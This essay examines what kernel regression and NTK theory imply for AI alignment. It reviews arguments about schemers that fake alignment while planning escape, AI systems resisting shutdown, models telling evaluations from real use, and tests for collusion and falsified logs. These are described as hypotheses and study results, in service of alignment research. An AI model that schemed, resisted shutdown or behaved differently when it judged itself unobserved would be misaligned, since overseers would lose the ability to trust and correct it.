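Writers on alignment have drawn conflicting conclusions from the idea that training a model on one case also changes its behaviour on similar cases. Some find it reassuring, since a model trained on human behaviour should stay close to that behaviour. Others expect trained values to fail in situations unlike any in the training data. Still others doubt that such a theory has much to do with an AI system's goals. Each conclusion depends on a different assumption about the kernel.

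| Conclusion | Assumption about the kernel |
|---|---|
| Models stay close to human behaviour, so hidden goals are unlikely | Cases that people consider alike are also similar according to the kernel, and remain so during training |
| Trained values give out in unprecedented situations, while capabilities carry on | The kernel is local, and distance weakens values more than capabilities |
| Kernel theory has little bearing on alignment | The kernel's eigenfunctions don't correspond to concepts such as deception |

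### Whether models stay close to human behaviour

The reassuring argument circulates on alignment forums in an informal version:

1. A training step on one case changes a model's behaviour in similar cases in a similar way.
2. Language models get most of their abilities by copying what people do in particular circumstances.
3. People rarely seize power in those circumstances.
4. A model trained this way will therefore rarely do so either, even in new situations.

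The claim about training steps holds for a small step in any network, even one whose kernel changes during training, as long as the network's current kernel defines similarity. But the conclusion concerns cases that people would call similar, and there is little evidence that the kernel's similarities match people's. None of the language models that Wynn and colleagues tested matched human similarity ratings closely. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, though few people would call the two similar.

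*Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* describes a version of this argument that Gillen used to teach and now rejects. He held that language models merely simulate the people who write text, that simulators are safe, and that a little fine-tuning can't turn a model into something very different from a simulator. He now thinks that any model capable of superhuman research must choose its actions for their consequences. On this view, the amount of reinforcement learning is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, because the capability already implies some pursuit of goals.

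Kernel regression also contradicts his old view. If situations share a similarity of only 0.05, fine-tuning on 100 varied cases carries 84% of the trained shift to otherwise unrelated situations, so a small amount of data can have a wide effect. Emergent misalignment is an example of this effect in real models.

One commenter replies to Gillen that a highly capable system needs only the ability to pursue goals, and may pursue different goals in different contexts. A learner with a local kernel would behave this way, since nearby training cases determine what it does in each context. Gillen expects such an arrangement to be unstable, just as a person who ignored free money on Tuesdays would regret it on Wednesday and try to change. Kernel regression can't settle this disagreement, because nothing in it corresponds to a system noticing and revising its own inconsistencies.

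Commenters also dispute whether copying human text keeps a model close to human thinking. Suppose a text gives a scrambled code followed by the password that produced it. The writer easily computed the code from the password, but a model that reads from left to right has to recover the password from the code. Predicting human text can therefore reward abilities that its writers didn't use. A critic answers that recovering passwords from strong codes is too hard to learn, so the model would find some easier approach.

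### Hidden goals and smooth functions

In 2024, Belrose and Pope made a more technical case for reassurance in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They attack an argument, from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that we should expect training to produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share people's aims while planning to escape and pursue its own. According to this argument, a schemer with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well in training, while a model that isn't scheming needs one of a few specific goals to do so, so there are more possible schemers.

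Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning implies that networks never generalize. They describe a network trained on 992 addition problems out of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers with up to four digits. Almost every function that fits those 992 problems is wrong on nearly all the others, yet networks learn to add. Networks can also represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on held-out cases, and these networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored close to chance on the test, compared with 98.5% for ordinary training.

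Kernel regression shows why counting the functions that fit the training labels doesn't tell us which one a learner will pick. Infinitely many functions may fit, but the learner picks the one with the smallest norm, and its Gaussian-process prior makes some functions far more probable than others. Defenders of counting accept this and weight the functions instead of counting them equally. One commenter argues that weighting by simplicity can still favour bad goals, because an instruction to pursue whatever random goal is in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Another replies that once the weights are known, counting adds nothing. For example, after a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

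*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states the general form of a counting argument, including the condition that we have no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. A kernel could provide such a reason, but only if it favours that outcome. Nobody has calculated whether the kernel of a real language model favours honest goals over deceptive ones.

Belrose and Pope do offer a reason of this kind. They argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it sees subtle signs that it has left the test environment. This argument appeals to spectral bias, and a two-case example shows what it requires.

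Suppose a model receives the same request in a test and in real use, and the kernel similarity between the two situations is s. The pattern of behaving the same way in both has eigenvalue 1 + s, and the pattern of behaving in opposite ways has eigenvalue 1 − s. The table compares the two patterns, with good behaviour coded as +1 and bad behaviour as −1.

| Similarity of test and real use | Extra time to learn opposite behaviour | Prior probability relative to the same behaviour |
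|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 99 times as long | 3 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.2 | 1.5 times as long | 0.66 |

The argument goes from very strong to very weak as the network gets better at distinguishing tests from real use. Current evidence suggests that models distinguish them easily. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a January 2026 post by Herd, reports that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, was extremely good at recognizing evaluations and rarely mistook anything else for one. Signs of a test that seem subtle to people may be prominent features for the model.

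Another objection is that a prior against complicated behaviour is weaker evidence once we assume a powerful AI. Most networks can't plan far ahead or keep up a deception, but anyone asking what a powerful AI would do has already assumed that training produced these abilities. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Kernel theory undermines the counting argument they criticize, but it doesn't support a probability that low.

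### Linear networks and visible goals

If hidden goals did form, researchers might be able to detect them. In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (2023), Beren Millidge suggested that networks represent most concepts as directions in their activations, which people could measure, amplify or remove. He cites a range of indirect evidence, including that averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from the same starting point often gives a working model, and that erasing a few directions can remove a concept. One explanation he proposes for this near-linearity is the NTK result that wide networks move little from their starting weights.

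That result concerns a different kind of linearity. A lazy network is linear in its parameters, which doesn't imply that it has a direction for honesty or deception. One commenter illustrates the difference with the function a·sin(x) + b·cos(y), which is linear in a and b but not in x and y. Millidge concedes in the comments that the NTK explanation is bad in its specifics, though he still finds it useful at a coarse level. Another commenter cites work showing that the kernels of realistic networks keep changing, and that kernels from the start or middle of training don't reproduce how the networks' performance scales.

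The evidence for linear features is stronger than the NTK argument for them, but it may be incomplete. Millidge himself notes that people may fail to notice nonlinear features. Training models so that linear detectors find nothing harmful could push dangerous behaviour into the features those detectors miss.

### Why capabilities might outlast values

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) is the classic statement of the worry. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to follow objectives described in English, to let designated characters remove it from games, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The training seems to work, but then the system becomes good at general reasoning, masters fields far from its training, and starts to resist shutdown. He compares this to human evolution, which gave people appetites that once led to reproduction. When people became intelligent enough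 to understand this, they kept the appetites and invented condoms so they could satisfy them without reproducing.

A kernel version of the worry would have these steps:

1. The influence of value training falls as situations become less similar to the training data.
2. A real opportunity to escape human control is unlike anything in that data.
3. Capabilities don't fall off in the same way.
4. In such a situation, the system will therefore be capable but no longer aligned.

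The first step requires a local kernel, which the measurements partly support. Harm from narrow fine-tuning declined with distance on average, though distance explained little about individual prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that rewarding good conduct in health conversations improved conduct in other fields, so the decline isn't always steep.

Under a fixed kernel, capabilities can generalize further than values only if their training data differ, because the same similarities govern both. Suppose unrelated situations have a similarity of 0.001, and a developer trains values on 1,000 distinct situations and a skill on 100,000. By the earlier formula, an unrelated situation receives 50% of the trained shift in values and 99% of the trained shift in skill. Training values on equally varied data would close this gap.

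Where value training has no influence, a language model with a fixed kernel would fall back to its pretrained mixture of good and bad human habits, which also isn't the outcome that Soares predicts. A determined effort to avoid shutdown would have to come from pretraining, from other training, or from reasoning that the kernel model leaves out.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent post written at the AI company Goodfire, makes a better case for the asymmetry. It argues that almost any training task rewards capability, even a badly designed one. A model trained on Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, instead of weather data, would still learn something useful. Value training doesn't tolerate such mistakes, because if raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, a sincere model scores worse than an agreeable one. This argument doesn't depend on a local kernel, since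 the post rejects the idea that the main problem is overfitting or confusion about what people want.

This objection would hold even if the kernel matched human similarity judgments perfectly. A good similarity measure extends whatever the labels reward to new situations, so it would extend agreeableness as faithfully as it would have extended sincerity.

The post also argues that models can correct flaws in their capabilities during use. Suppose training left a model with the false belief that problems involving logarithms usually have answers starting with 2. When it models a suspension bridge, its code fails or its results conflict, and it can trace the error. Now suppose training left it wanting to be nice but also to make people dependent on it. Nothing in the world contradicts that desire. If the model reflects on the desire, its current values determine whether it keeps it, and it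 might just as well stop wanting to be nice.

In regression terms, a model can keep getting new labels for factual predictions from the world in the situations its old data don't cover, but it gets no labels for values this way. People can provide those, as in Soares's earlier proposal for a learner that asks its operators. The post allows that a model might want to have the values its trainers intended and would then look for such corrections. But developers would first have to instil that desire reliably enough for it to outweigh the model's other desires.

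### Whether judging is easier than acting

Millidge argues for the opposite asymmetry in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He mainly claims that judging whether an outcome is good is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. He thinks people's problems rarely come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Language models also learn a lot about human values from text, because people constantly discuss those values.

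He adds that reward models are often just a small network or a single linear layer on top of a language model, but still work well. Kernel theory applies quite directly to the linear case, since training only a linear layer is regression with a fixed kernel. The theory supports his claim when the language model already has the right features and people have compared answers that differ in those features.

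Millidge also points out that a judge can be cautious by treating uncertain outcomes as bad, while an agent has to handle uncertainty much more precisely to achieve anything. This requires a reliable measure of uncertainty, which the reward-model results show is hard to get.

Strong optimization makes a judge's errors more serious, as Millidge acknowledges. Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the system would pick something like cleaning the room forever and never operating. They use this example to show that optimizing a learned score needn't produce scheming, but it also shows that a judge that is accurate on ordinary plans can be wrong about the plan it scores highest.

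A model that judges conduct well may still act badly. In the kernel view, a question about whether an act is right and a task in which the model could perform the act are different inputs, so training on the question affects behaviour in the task only as far as the two are similar. OpenAI's midtraining study found a clear effect on multiple-choice questions about AI conduct but no consistent effect when models worked as agents. Soares had said in advance that he wouldn't find good answers to moral questions reassuring. Millidge's argument is therefore more convincing about what models can recognize than about what they will do, and he says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly from learned habit.

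### Whether kernel theory is relevant to alignment

In *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022), Larsen and Gillen considered what NTK theory implies for alignment and concluded, "Unfortunately, not too much." In their experiment, the kernel's later eigenfunctions were all sine waves, and they saw no way to use such functions to express a question such as whether a network is deceptive.

One commenter proposed that the waves come from symmetry, a more general explanation than their first guess, which was that the network was learning a wave. They dropped that guess after Larsen and Gillen replied that the eigenfunctions depend on the inputs and not on the labels. In the symmetry argument, the inputs are evenly spaced around a circle and similarity depends only on the distance between them. Shifting every input by one place then leaves all the similarities unchanged, so the kernel matrix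 K and the shift matrix S satisfy KS = SK. Such matrices share eigenvectors, and the eigenvectors of a shift are sine and cosine waves.

Larsen and Gillen spaced their inputs evenly between −π and π, which gives roughly this symmetry. They objected that an exact symmetry would produce pairs of equal eigenvalues, while theirs all seemed to be different. The ends of the interval break the symmetry, which could explain the difference. If symmetry is the explanation, the waves come mainly from the choice of inputs. A collection of conversations has no comparable symmetry.

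Lin's results with Gemma support this reply, because the top eigenvectors there matched grammatical properties instead of waves. They also came from the kernel of a trained network, whose features had changed during training. An eigenvector ψ assigns a number only to the N cases used to compute it, but Lin notes that it can score any new input x with

F(x) = Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ) K(xᵢ, x)

Nobody has found an eigenvector that matches deception as closely as some match grammar. If one did, this formula would give a deception score for new prompts.

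The claim that eigenfunctions can't express deception is also mathematically too strong. Any set of labels on N cases, including labels that mark which answers are deceptive, is a weighted sum of the kernel matrix's N eigenvectors. Given enough labelled cases, a researcher could calculate how much of the deception labelling lies in eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and so how easily a network with that kernel would learn it. Reliable labels are hard to get, especially if the deception is skilful.

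This calculation describes what a model does, not why. Two models that give the same answers to every prompt are the same function, whatever their internal goals. Belrose and Pope argue that this loses little, because a difference in goals that didn't affect behaviour in any possible situation would have no practical consequences. That may be right in principle, but developers can examine only a small part of a model's behaviour, and they need to know the reasons behind it to predict the rest.

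A broader objection is that theories of learning work at the wrong level. Understanding transistors isn't enough to understand the program running on them, and the same program can run on very different hardware. Similarly, networks with different internal components often learn much the same function. One reply is that a theory of data, architecture and generalization is fewer levels away from a theory of values than transistors are from a computer game. Another is that we can make useful predictions about a system without a complete account of it, as we do with animals and other people.

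The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. Kernel theory hasn't helped anyone determine a particular model's goals, but it has helped somewhat to determine which training examples affect which behaviour. For example, when Wang, Liu and colleagues selected general training data by kernel similarity, their models improved more on specialist tasks than with random selection. Similarly, Davidovich and Ringel's limits on which algorithms wide transformers can learn rule out some computations but imply nothing about goals.

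### Broadening the training situations

In his post, Herd proposes training models on the decisions that people worry about instead of hoping that good conduct in ordinary chats will extend to them. In one example, a user argues convincingly that the model should help copy its own weights out of the developer's control. In others, the model encounters a strong argument that its real goal differs from the stated one, or realizes that it could steer people toward a better-run world. Herd would vary details that shouldn't matter, such as each scenario's setting and length, and make these scenarios a small part of the overall training.

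Herd compares this with teaching a network to recognize forks. If the training images show forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork lies in a gap in the data, a six-tined fork lies just beyond its edge, and some other forks are far from any training example. A Gaussian kernel on the number of tines shows how these cases can differ. Suppose the output is 0 everywhere before training and 1 for three and five tines afterward.

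| Bandwidth | Four tines | Six tines | Eight tines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The developer should extend the edges of the data at either bandwidth, but needs to fill the gap only at the narrower one, because the gap causes no trouble at the wider one. Nobody knows the corresponding bandwidth for moral situations.

A commenter objects that nobody knows how to define the relevant dimensions, because sequences of words have no natural order as the number of tines does. The space of possible texts is also so large that covering slightly more of it could require vastly more data. Herd agrees that this is unsolved. He adds that a model may have separate features for being honest when someone can check and being honest in general, and training could strengthen the wrong one. The NTK does define similarity between any two texts, but Reddy and colleagues'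 results for Mistral show that the kernel before fine-tuning can be misleading.

The most serious objection is that models may recognize the new scenarios as artificial. According to one commenter, Anthropic did roughly what Herd proposes with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more aware of being evaluated. Herd calls this really bad news and suggests more varied contexts might help.

We can use the earlier model of shared and private features to estimate how much damage this could do. Suppose any two distinct situations have a similarity of 0.05, except that the invented scenarios share an artificial quality that raises their similarity to one another to 0.25.

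| Training cases | Share of the trained shift in a new invented scenario | Share in a new real situation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | 97% | 19% |
| Unlimited invented scenarios | 100% | 20% |
| 50 invented scenarios and 50 real situations | 98% | 74% |

A developer who trained only on invented scenarios and tested on others of the same kind would see near-perfect results, even though most of the training's effect would not carry over to real use. Adding more such scenarios would barely help. Replacing half of them with real situations would help a great deal, because artificiality could no longer explain the desired behaviour across all the training data. These numbers illustrate why the same commenter calls measurement the hard part of the proposal.

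Another commenter asks where the good examples would come from. If developers had a process that reliably produced good actions in unfamiliar situations, they could use it directly. If their process produced only vague and obvious answers, training on them would achieve little. Herd replies that training is still worthwhile because the trained behaviour takes fewer resources to produce and is harder for a capable model to ignore than a prompt instruction.

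He is more worried that some of this training would amount to lying. If most of a model's training rewards seeking power, and a final stage teaches it to say it never would, a model that reasons well may conclude that the final stage was mistaken. A simpler form of this conflict occurs with a fixed kernel, where opposite labels on similar cases partly cancel. *Selective Generalization* (2025) found a consistent trade-off between improving capabilities and preserving alignment, and found that merely including alignment data in the training mix was not enough.

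Developers can also try to change what the model learns from each example. Li and colleagues report that training on documents about a model's intended values, before the usual alignment training, substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents. If the added training works by changing which situations the model treats as similar, it could help a limited set of examples guide behaviour in more situations.

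### Checking the distance to expected use

A developer could also compare the value data with the situations in which people will use the model. Prompts far from all the value data would be good candidates for human judgments and further training. Computing the NTK directly takes a lot of compute and memory. Lin estimates that storing the gradients for 1,000 cases and 100 possible outputs would take 40,000 gigabytes even for a model with 100 million parameters, though her method avoids storing them. Similarity of activations is easier to compute, but it is an incomplete substitute.

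Such a check can identify regions that the training data don't cover, but it can't show that a region close to the data is safe. Small changes in wording sometimes produced large changes in harm at almost the same distance from the training data. Developers also have no records of unprecedented situations to compare with the training data, so they would have to invent them, which brings back the problem of artificial scenarios.

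OpenAI's study is a useful example of testing at several distances from the training data. The researchers tested the models on questions close to the training documents, real but anonymized ChatGPT conversations that were likely to elicit deception, programming tasks that the models could pass only by cheating, and tasks that tested whether they would secretly break rules. The model trained on stories about well-behaved AI systems did best of the three on tests of collusion and falsifying logs, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents. Anyone who had tested it only on questions like those stories would have concluded that the training worked.
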